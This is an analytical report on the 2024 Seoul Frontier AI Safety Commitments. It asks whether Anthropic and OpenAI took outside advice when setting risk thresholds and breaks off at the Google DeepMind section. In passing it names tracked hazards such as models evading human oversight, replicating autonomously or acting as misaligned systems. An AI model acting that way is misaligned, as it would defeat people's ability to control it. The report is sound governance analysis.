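# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: outside input into developers' risk thresholds

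## What the developers agreed to in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) are eight voluntary undertakings on severe risks from advanced AI. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, on behalf of sixteen organisations that develop AI. Four more developers joined later. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most advanced models and at what point it would regard those risks as intolerable. When deciding where that point lies, signatories should take input from "trusted actors", including their own governments "as appropriate". These promises are the starting point for judging whether signatories took outside advice, and whether it changed which dangers they watch for or only the level at which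 they would act.

### The summit and the signatories

The Seoul summit followed the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park six months earlier. The UK government's press release for the opening day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, describes two days of talks. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired an online meeting of national leaders on 21 May, and ministers met the next day.

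The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records one later change to the list of signatories, on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that day that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined. This brought the total to twenty. The Seoul Commitments give a role to each signatory's home government, meaning that of the country where it is headquartered, so it is most useful to group the signatories by country.

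| Home government | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The US government is therefore the home government of more than half of the signatories. The UK government, which did much to bring about the agreement, is the home government of none of them, unless one counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google, an American signatory.

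Signatories had until the next summit in the series to publish their frameworks. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) lists that summit as 10–11 February 2025 in Paris, so the last four developers signed three days before the deadline.

### The eight commitments

The text is short. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, the commitments fall under three outcomes: managing risk (I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII). In summary, signatories will:

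- **I.** assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment, and consider outside evaluations as appropriate;
- **II.** set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close a model comes to them;
- **III.** explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds;
- **IV.** set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it at all;
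- **V.** keep investing in their ability to do all of this;
- **VI.** assign roles, responsibilities and resources inside the organisation;
- **VII.** tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, and share more sensitive details with trusted actors as appropriate;
- **VIII.** explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the developer's adherence to it.

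Under commitment II, thresholds "should be defined with input from trusted actors", including "organisations' respective home governments ...". Signatories should also explain how they decided on their thresholds and give examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. The text defines "frontier AI" (roughly, general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones) and "home governments", but not "trusted actors".

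### How a framework works

Developers' frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, have different names but much the same design. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) divides that design into risk identification, evaluation against thresholds, mitigation and governance. In practice, each step depends on the one before. One example is how OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) treats biological weapons.

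The developer first lists the kinds of severe harm or dangerous capability that it will track. OpenAI's list covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The developer then does threat modelling, which means working out who might cause the harm, what stands in their way today and how a model could remove that obstacle. Someone trying to make a biological weapon, for example, might lack a plan for distribution or the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. OpenAI reasoned that helping existing experts adds limited risk, since they already know most of what they need, while helping people with basic training puts the weapon within reach of many more people.

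The developer uses the threat model to derive a threshold, the level at which the hazard becomes intolerable unless mitigated. OpenAI used a scale of four levels. At "low", a model is no more useful than a search engine or a textbook. At "medium", it gives experts meaningful help in creating a known threat. At "high", it enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or someone who has taken an introductory university course to create a CBRN threat. "Critical" covers, among other things, a model that can run the whole process through connected laboratory equipment with no human involved.

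Evaluations show where a given model falls on such a scale. Some are sets of questions written by experts, and others are uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. OpenAI planned to test each model in its most dangerous known form, including versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, both with and without safeguards. The safeguards consist of barriers that stop users from drawing out a dangerous capability and security measures that keep anyone from stealing the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model.

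The last step is to decide whether to deploy the model or develop it further. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, the company could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls rules of this kind "if-then commitments". Some have already applied in practice. In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it exceeded a threshold.

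### Adding a hazard and moving a threshold

Outside advice can enter this chain at more than one point. If a developer's framework tracks only cyberattacks and a biosecurity institute persuades the developer to track biological weapons too, the institute has added a hazard, and the developer will run tests that it would not otherwise have run. In another case, the framework might already list biological weapons, with the threshold at the point where a model helps a trained biologist design a new pathogen. The institute might argue that the danger becomes intolerable sooner, once a model can guide a student through making a known pathogen. If the developer agrees and moves the threshold, the institute has contributed to calibration, which means deciding where the threshold for a listed hazard lies, or how to word and measure it.

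Calibrating a threshold may matter as much as adding a hazard to the list, or more. A stricter threshold can hold back a model that was about to go on sale, whereas a new hazard has little effect until someone sets a testable threshold for it. But only adding hazards can cover risks the developer overlooked or left out.

OpenAI's revisions to its Preparedness Framework have changed both the calibration of its thresholds and its list of hazards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reproduces the thresholds from the framework's second version. For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches the "high" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. Helping an expert with a novel threat counts only at the "critical" level, and only if the threat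 is highly dangerous. The second version also removed persuasion from the tracked categories. The 2023 version had a standing process for identifying "unknown unknowns" that might deserve new categories.

Developers that track the same hazard can set different thresholds for it. Among the thresholds that METR collected, Anthropic's covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm, at a severe scale, one would expect from actors with low to medium resources. Magic's biological threshold covers models that could help a non-expert synthesise a viable pandemic agent. It is hard to say which is strictest. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes companies' thresholds as generally ad hoc, with limited justification for the levels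 they chose.

Most thresholds describe what a model can do, not how much risk it poses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which draws on practice in other industries, finds it unclear whether capability thresholds keep risk to an acceptable level. To settle that, a developer would have to state the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity of harm. The Seoul Commitments allow thresholds based on capabilities or estimates of risk, as well as on safeguards or the context of deployment, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Governments at the summit announced that they meant to identify thresholds as well. Depending on the type of threshold, an outside adviser might face a technical question about what a model enables or a political one about how much danger the public should bear, and technical expertise gives an adviser no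 special authority on the political question.

### What came before Seoul

Outsiders were helping to write developers' frameworks before the Seoul summit, beginning with the first, which Anthropic (2023) put into effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic thanks ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, for "substantial advice and collaboration", and credits ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano with consultation on the tests for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. For biological weapons, Anthropic said it would determine threat models with biosecurity experts, whom it did not name. OpenAI's first framework followed in December, and Google DeepMind had one by the time of the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the first edition of its comparison, lists these three companies as the signatories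 that had released detailed policies beforehand.

The UK government had also been pressing for such documents. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI outlined their safety policies in October 2023, ahead of the Bletchley summit, at the Technology Secretary's request. The government announced the policies in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* and published a longer paper of advice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on the same day.

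That paper had already advised developers to engage with external stakeholders when developing thresholds, and envisaged thresholds "set in consultation with relevant external stakeholders including relevant government authorities". It also gave a reason, which the Seoul text does not: risk thresholds often concern harms that a developer imposes on the rest of society, and some groups may bear more of them than others. On that argument, developers owe consultation to the people at risk, as well as using it to gain expertise.

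In some respects the 2023 advice went further than the Seoul Commitments. It called for thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. It also suggested that developers inform government authorities when a model meets a threshold and again before deployment, which has no direct equivalent in the Seoul text. But the advice was a list of options, and the government stated plainly that companies did not have to enact it, whereas sixteen organisations agreed to the shorter Seoul version.

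Signatories may therefore report outside input that did not result from the Seoul Commitments. Anthropic, for example, was taking advice on its evaluations eight months before it signed.

### No enforcement body

The Seoul Commitments are explicitly voluntary. They establish no body to check compliance and carry no penalty for a breach. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they publish the change and their reasons. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the agreement in the UK government press release but added that regulation would have to accompany it.

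The commitments have no enforcer, and in a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model, UK lawmakers used a parliamentary question and an open letter, which can embarrass a company but cannot compel it to act. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was discussing frameworks with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). The following month, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise by releasing the model without key safety information (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025).

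Legislators have since made part of the Seoul Commitments compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework covering how they define and assess thresholds. The code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act commits its signatories to measurable tiers of risk. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (9 November 2026), nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, still cite the Seoul Commitments as groundwork for further cooperation. The United States did not sign the declaration, which does not mention thresholds. By December 2025, METR had found published frameworks from twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories.

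## Turning the clause into questions that can be checked

Before checking whether one of those twelve frameworks shows that the developer took outside advice, a reader must work out what the developer promised. The promise is one sentence in commitment II, and nearly every phrase in it can be read loosely or strictly.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

| Phrase | Weakest reasonable reading | Strongest reasonable reading |
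|---|---|---|
| "should" | A recommendation that a signatory may decline | An undertaking like the others, so a signatory that departs from it owes a reason |
| "defined with input from" | The developer heard some outside views while writing its thresholds | Outsiders commented on draft thresholds early enough to change them, and the developer weighed their advice |
| "trusted actors" | Anyone outside the company whom the developer trusts | Bodies that the public also has grounds to trust, for their expertise and independence |
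| "including" home governments | Governments are one example of a suitable adviser | The home government is among the advisers unless there is a good reason to leave it out |
| "as appropriate" | The developer decides whether to ask its government | The developer asks whenever its government has relevant knowledge or responsibilities |

In AGORA's copy of the text, "They will" introduces the first five commitments, which include setting out thresholds. The text uses "should" for outside input, which suggests a weaker duty. But the UK government announced in a press release on the same day that companies "will take input from trusted actors". A press release cannot amend the text, but it shows how one of the two governments behind the agreement understood it. The fairest reading is that signatories should normally take input, and any that took none should be able to explain why.

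"Defined with" implies a time limit, because comments that arrive after a developer has published its thresholds can shape only the next version. "Input" is much weaker than approval, since a developer may consider advice and reject it.

The commitments do not define "trusted actors", but the other labels in the text offer some clues. Commitment I refers to independent third-party evaluators, home governments and bodies that those governments deem appropriate. Commitment VIII refers to "external actors", such as governments, civil society, academics and the public. "Trusted actors" appears in commitments II and VII. In VII, they receive information too sensitive to publish, so they must at least be able to keep it confidential. Nothing in the text excludes civil society or the public from commitment II. One could argue that the phrase means the same people in both commitments, which would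 leave out most of these groups, but advice on thresholds does not always involve secrets.

"As appropriate" comes directly after "home governments" and most naturally qualifies only them. A signatory may therefore have grounds for not consulting its government, but it is still expected to consult someone. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers disclose, "as appropriate", how they received input from outside experts or other stakeholders, such as home governments. This wording gives developers discretion over whether to report the input, which commitment II does not.

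### What else thresholds need

Thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements to which the developer's home government is party. On the weakest reading, a threshold must simply not contradict a treaty. On a stronger reading, a developer whose government has joined the Biological Weapons Convention should not set a threshold that allows enough help with such weapons to defeat the convention's purpose. On either reading, a treaty written to bind states gives little guidance on how much help from an AI model to allow.

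The word "how" in the requirement to explain how a developer decided on its thresholds points to a process, and an account of that process would be incomplete if it left out the outside advisers, though a lenient reader would accept a sentence of justification. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance instead calls for developers to explain why they chose their thresholds, which they can do without mentioning anyone else. Even that rationale often stays implicit, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025).

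A useful example of an intolerable situation describes who is using the model, what it enables them to do and what harm follows, rather than just restating the threshold. For instance, a small criminal group might use the model to shut down a regional power grid that the group could not have breached alone. A reader can then check whether the threshold would cover that case.

### Evaluations, briefings and explanations

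Commitment II is easy to confuse with commitments I, VII and VIII, which also involve outsiders.

Commitment I concerns the results of evaluations. Suppose a government institute tests a finished model and finds that it can guide a novice through most of the steps to making a nerve agent. The developer uses that result to judge whether the model has reached its chemical weapons threshold. The institute has had no part in setting that threshold, so its work would count under commitment II only if it also advised on the threshold, or if the developer revised the threshold in light of the results. The newsletter article *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* conflates the two commitments, describing thresholds developed "in concert with" home governments and external evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar slip in a footnote that attributes the sentence on trusted actors to commitment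 I.

Under commitment VII, developers give information to the outside world. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what a company could share before it trains a model, including the planned dates, the expected computing power and whether it expects the model to approach a threshold. A government that received all of this would contribute to the threshold only if it replied with advice.

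Commitment VIII only requires developers to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part, so a developer could comply by explaining that nobody did. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes further in its summary, writing that external actors "should be engaged" in assessing risks and frameworks. Commitments II and VIII can overlap, since an outsider who reviews draft thresholds gives input under commitment II and helps assess the adequacy of the framework under commitment VIII.

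### Input on thresholds, not on the choice of hazards

Commitment II calls for outside input on "these thresholds", but no commitment requires input on which hazards to track. The text names no hazards, and signatories decide for themselves which risks are severe enough to need a threshold. Ministers at the same summit were more specific. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the examples of models helping with chemical or biological weapons and being able to evade human oversight.

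One can object that choosing hazards is part of setting thresholds. Nobody can define a threshold without first choosing a hazard, and leaving a hazard off the list has the same effect as setting its threshold too high for any model to reach. On this view, a developer that decides to ignore manipulation and then consults outsiders about thresholds for biological and cyber risks has kept the most important threshold decision to itself.

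Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, lend this objection some support. They write that without a common definition of intolerable risks, setting thresholds begins from "an incomplete premise". Their own consultation about thresholds also helped to lengthen their list of hazards, which shows how advice on one question can affect the other. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered intolerable risks from the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. After a workshop, written comments and a new draft of the EU's code of practice, they widened the scope to include discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

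Even so, the narrower reading fits the text better. Someone must choose a hazard before a threshold can be set for it, but a developer can do that alone, ask experts where each threshold should lie and still satisfy the sentence. Commitment V also separately lists "risk assessment and identification" and "thresholds definition" among the abilities that signatories will keep improving. The UK government's advice of October 2023 had made a similar distinction, with outside expertise informing the assessment of "all plausible and consequential risks" and stakeholders consulted separately about thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is less consistent. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* covers identifying risks and setting thresholds in separate chapters, but the forum's earlier guidance lists the definition of thresholds under both headings.

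Commitments V and VIII give outsiders a little more influence over the hazard list. Under commitment V, signatories will take into account best practice, international standards and science on identifying risks, which they can do by reading, without consulting anyone. Under commitment VIII, an outside reviewer might judge a framework inadequate because it omits a serious hazard, and the developer would then have to explain the reviewer's role. But neither commitment obliges a developer to seek such a review.

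A signatory that took outside advice only on calibration can therefore have kept commitment II in full. Adding a hazard on outside advice goes beyond what the commitment requires. If an institute proposes a threshold for a hazard that the developer has never tracked, and the developer adopts it, that one piece of advice is input on a threshold and also adds a hazard to the developer's list.

### Who could count as a trusted actor

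The fullest evidence on whom experts would want to consult comes from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. Respondents most favoured input from academic and research institutions (1.43), followed by civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12), the people most affected by the risks (1.04) and the general public (0.66). They strongly disagreed that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly disagreed that governments alone should (−0.42). The question about input did not include national governments, so the survey cannot settle how much weight a home government's advice deserves. About 70% of the invitations went to the OECD's own network of experts, many of whom advise on policy,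 which may have influenced the results.

Governments, academics and specialist evaluators have different strengths and weaknesses as advisers. Governments hold classified knowledge about weapons and hostile groups, which may let an official with a security clearance spot a flaw in a threat model that an academic could not. But a government may be the developer's customer or favor its own industry, and officials may be unable to publish their reasons. Academics can usually disagree in public, but few have worked with unreleased models. Specialist evaluators often have, but they depend on developers for access.

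Paid contractors may have the best expertise and the most time to spend on the problem, but a contractor hoping for another contract has a reason to be agreeable. Among the 98 statements that Schuett and colleagues put to experts, agreement was second highest for the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). Paying people for skilled work is normal and need not disqualify an adviser, but the developer should disclose the payment.

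Industry bodies raise a different difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold, based on discussions among member firms and the wider biosafety community. For any one member, the other firms are literally outsiders, but they sell similar products and share an interest in thresholds they can all accept. The biosafety specialists have a much better claim to be trusted actors, so a developer that relies on such a consensus should identify them.

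Some survey respondents doubted that lay people knew enough to give useful technical input. That is a good reason not to ask them whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, but they can still be asked how much danger they are willing to bear. At a session that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held during the Paris summit, participants acknowledged that thresholds depend on value judgements and called for continuous engagement with civil society, academia and the public. The OECD's account of that session, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, includes a warning about groupthink, because developers focus on similar risks and people with other expertise might prioritise different ones. Even the Frontier Model Forum accepts that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse".

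No single group offers security clearance, technical skill and independence together, but "actors" is plural, so a developer can combine several groups. A sensible minimum is that the adviser is outside the developer's control and that readers can learn enough about it, including who paid it, to judge it for themselves. A paid biosecurity consultancy could meet that standard, but a committee of the developer's own staff could not.

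### The five questions

These readings lead to five questions that one can put to any framework.

1. **Does it report outside input?** Otherwise a reader cannot tell thresholds that the developer defined with input from thresholds that it set alone.
2. **Does it name the source?** Trust depends on who the adviser is. A name lets readers look into the adviser's expertise and funding, shows whether the home government took part, and gives them someone to ask whether the consultation happened.
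3. **Does it say which step the input reached?** Advice on thresholds counts towards commitment II. Advice on evaluations or safeguards may be just as valuable, but it does not count.
4. **Does it say what the source advised?** An adviser who endorsed a threshold and one who called it reckless have both given input.
5. **Does it say what changed as a result?** "Nothing, for the following reasons" is a complete answer, because input does not include a veto.

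The first three questions test whether a signatory did what commitment II describes. The fourth and fifth go beyond its wording, although a thorough explanation of how the developer decided on its thresholds would answer them. Only the answers to these two can show a reader of the framework whether outsiders added a hazard or helped with calibration.

Consider an invented but typical sentence: "We developed this framework in consultation with leading biosecurity experts and government partners, whose feedback strengthened our approach to catastrophic risk." A reader could use it to answer the first question but not the other four. It gives no names for the experts and no country for the government partners. "This framework" could mean the thresholds, the security measures or the wording of the introduction. The sentence leaves out the advice and doesn't identify the change that "strengthened"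 the approach. A reader might reasonably believe that some consultation took place but couldn't tell whether it affected a threshold.

A developer could pass all five questions in about sixty words. Suppose it wrote instead: "We paid the Ridgeway Institute to review our draft threshold for biological weapons. The institute advised us that the threshold, which covered only help for trained biologists, should also cover help for undergraduates. We made that change. It also advised us to set a threshold for large-scale manipulation. We have not done so, because we do not yet know how to test for it." The imaginary institute changed the calibration of one threshold but did not get a new hazard added, and readers can judge the developer's reason for that.

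### When a framework reports nothing

Commitment II does not require a signatory to publish who gave input. Raman and colleagues read the Seoul pledges as requiring reports on how trusted actors took part, which is too strong a reading of commitment II alone but reasonable given the rest of the text. Signatories agreed to "demonstrate" what they had done by publishing a framework. Under commitment VII, they also agreed to be transparent about how they carry out commitments I to VI, which include taking input on thresholds.

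Commitment VII allows companies to withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* drew attention to this exception on the day of the announcement. Belfield points out that it requires weighing the drawbacks of disclosure against the benefits, so commercial sensitivity alone does not justify secrecy. He suggests splitting some sensitive information in two. On security, for instance, a company could state publicly that it considers its protections sufficient and give the details only to trusted actors. Advice on thresholds could be split in the same way. A company could usually publish an expert's name and the step on which they advised without danger, even where publishing the expert's account of how a model could help someone make a pathogen might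 well be dangerous.

The exception covers commitments I to VI but not commitment VIII, which requires a developer to give an explanation even if no outsider took part. A signatory that says nothing anywhere about outsiders has therefore failed to give the explanation it agreed to give. Commitment VIII does not specify where the explanation must appear. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance places it in the framework, but a developer might put it in a report on a particular model, so a fair assessor would look there too.

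A developer may take outside advice without reporting it, so the right entry for a framework that mentions no outside advice is "not reported". "None" is right only where the developer states that it consulted nobody. Silence is still some evidence that a developer had no adviser to name, because naming a respected one brings credit and usually has little downside. The strength of that evidence depends on how often developers report the advice they take. Suppose 50 of 100 developers consulted outsiders. If 80% of those 50 say so, 60 developers are silent, and 10 of them, or one in six, took advice. If only 40% say so, 80 are silent, and 30 of them, or three in eight, took advice. Nobody knows the actual reporting rate, but confidentiality agreements and classified briefings lower it.

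A developer's report that it sought outside input also calls for some caution. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes self-reporting, with no external verification, as the only accountability mechanism behind frontier developers' voluntary commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) finds that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. A developer's statement that it consulted an institute is evidence that it did, but the evidence is much stronger if the institute confirms what it advised.

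## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they provide the longest record of how developers revise their hazard lists and thresholds. All three report taking outside advice, but in five of their frameworks they never say what an adviser recommended or what they changed as a result. Most of the advice they report concerns which hazards to track or how to assess models, not the thresholds that commitment II covers.

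Two of the three companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had rewritten their frameworks by the February 2025 deadline. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect in October 2024, and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) came out on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit. Later versions include version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (2026), from July, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework (2026), from April.

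OpenAI was still using the beta of its Preparedness Framework at the deadline, and METR (2025) relied on the beta when it compared frameworks the following month. The beta dates from December 2023, so it does not cover anything OpenAI did in response to the Seoul commitments. OpenAI replaced the beta in April 2025 and has since added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document written to meet Californian and EU rules.

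The five frameworks answer the first three questions as follows.

| Framework | Outside input? | Source | Step it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | Yes | Frontier Model Forum; unnamed experts, forecasters and groups | Choice of hazards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Planned, for reports on risk | No names | Assessment of risk |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, "where appropriate" | Frontier Model Forum, US government, European Commission; unnamed academics and experts | Choice of hazards |
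| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Yes | Seven named organisations; unnamed researchers | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | In general terms | "Industry forums", external experts and governments, with no names | Reviews of the framework; assessment of models |

### Anthropic

In version 2.0, Anthropic reported that it had chosen its hazards using "commissioned research reports, discussions with domain experts, input from expert forecasters", published research, conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, and internal discussions. This was more than commitment II required it to report.

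It is harder to tell whether the advice also covered thresholds, because Anthropic's table gives each hazard and its level in a single phrase. A generous reader could count advice on the CBRN entry, for example, as advice on the threshold. Anthropic does not name the experts or the "many external groups" it thanks for guidance on the policy. It does credit METR with introducing the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and says the document "helps satisfy" the Seoul Commitments.

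Anthropic also admitted in a footnote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN weapons. Outside advice on setting one would have helped most here, but the footnote only describes Anthropic sharing information with others. The company kept a confidential list of the specific capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Those bodies may well have commented on it, but the policy does not mention asking them to.

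In version 2.0, Anthropic also added a threshold for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, reasoning that such models could advance AI faster than people could evaluate the risks. Under the 2023 policy, a model that reached the threshold for autonomous replication automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 turned that threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and now believed that the capability at that level did not require the stricter safeguards.

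The company credits no outsider with either decision. Autonomous replication, the hazard that lost its threshold, is also the one with the best-documented outside advice. ARC Evals and Paul Christiano had advised on the tests for it in 2023, but readers cannot tell whether they agreed with removing the threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, changing what it must do when a model reaches a threshold. The first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Each threshold now comes with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to take one set whatever its rivals do. It recommends the other, more ambitious set to the whole industry but does not promise to follow it alone, because it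 fears that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Crossing a threshold now obliges the company to stop only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals, so advice on where to put a threshold matters less than it did.

The July 2026 version has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. In it, Anthropic does not explain how it chose the thresholds, thank outside groups, or mention the Seoul Commitments.

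Anthropic's policy no longer covers cyber operations. It never set a threshold for them, but in version 2.0 Anthropic listed them among the capabilities that needed significant investigation. Anthropic undertook to engage with experts in cyber operations, aiming to set a threshold in a later version. It said it might instead find stricter safeguards unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same capabilities. In version 3.4, Anthropic reports neither a threshold nor a finding that stricter safeguards are unnecessary. In that version's changelog, it describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the launch post, where it presents the changes as lessons from more than two years with the policy.

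Anthropic also removed the explicit threshold for radiological and nuclear weapons, again without giving a reason in the policy itself. It may still be testing for all of these dangers. It deals with legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, in separate compliance documents, and its risk reports can cover more threats than the policy lists. But readers cannot learn from the policy what the cyber experts advised, or whether they favoured dropping the subject.

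Outsiders have a larger role at a later stage in version 3.4. Anthropic will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and will "usually" seek feedback on the draft from "trusted external parties". It is also working towards full public reviews by outside organisations. These reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on working with AI companies. A review is compulsory if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can also request a review.

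These reviewers nearly fit the strongest reading of "trusted actors", but their task is to judge whether Anthropic has assessed its risks well, which falls under commitment VIII rather than commitment II.

The best-documented case of comments changing a threshold appears in Anthropic's online log of revisions. Version 3.0 had defined the threshold for automated research as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers noted that the wording was unclear. It could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic specified the first. The log entry describes the comment and the change but doesn't name the readers. The example is modest because the readers commented after publication and Anthropic regarded the change as a clarification. In July the company revised the same threshold again, citing issues that had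 "come up in discussion", without saying with whom.

### OpenAI

When OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it introduced explicit criteria for deciding which hazards to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has a second group of categories for research into emerging capabilities.

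Under these criteria, an outside adviser who proposes a new hazard must also show how to measure it. A danger that nobody can yet test for stays off the tracked list, however severe it might be. The requirement is practical, since a threshold that nobody can test is of little use, but it favours hazards that developers already study.

It is unclear whether outsiders helped to write the criteria. OpenAI's launch post, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, credits "insights from external experts" for the update as a whole, along with the company's own testing and lessons from the field. Fortune (2025) reported that some AI safety and security experts praised the updated framework's clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns. These experts are named and their views are public, but they were responding to a finished document, so they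 could influence only a later version.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company identifies severe risks. The process includes feedback, "where appropriate", from academic researchers, independent experts, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, the US government, the European Commission and other agencies. The framework then lists the hazards and presents them as the result of this analysis. Of the three companies, only OpenAI names its home government as a source of advice on which hazards to track.

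However, the passage describes a standing process and does not record a particular consultation. Because it includes the words "where appropriate", it would be accurate whether the US government had commented on every hazard or on none. Under a separate and even looser section on external experts, OpenAI "may" seek their input when assessing risks or judging whether safeguards are sufficient, for example through independent evaluations or expert opinions on a proposed deployment.

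OpenAI does not report any advice on where its thresholds lie. For biological and chemical weapons, the second of the document's three tiers carries over the "high" threshold from the second Preparedness Framework. The document's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that come from California's law. OpenAI still decides how capable a model must be before such harm becomes a serious possibility.

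Government advice would be hardest to replace on nuclear weapons. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked all CBRN threats, but the 2025 version tracks only biological and chemical ones. The Frontier Governance Framework restores the full CBRN category, though the wording of its upper tiers focuses on biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says that the knowledge needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, that there are considerable physical obstacles, such as access to fissile material, and that it cannot study the danger fully outside a classified setting. It therefore plans to "engage with national security stakeholders" on how to assess nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI does not report receiving any advice from officials on this so far.

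### Google DeepMind

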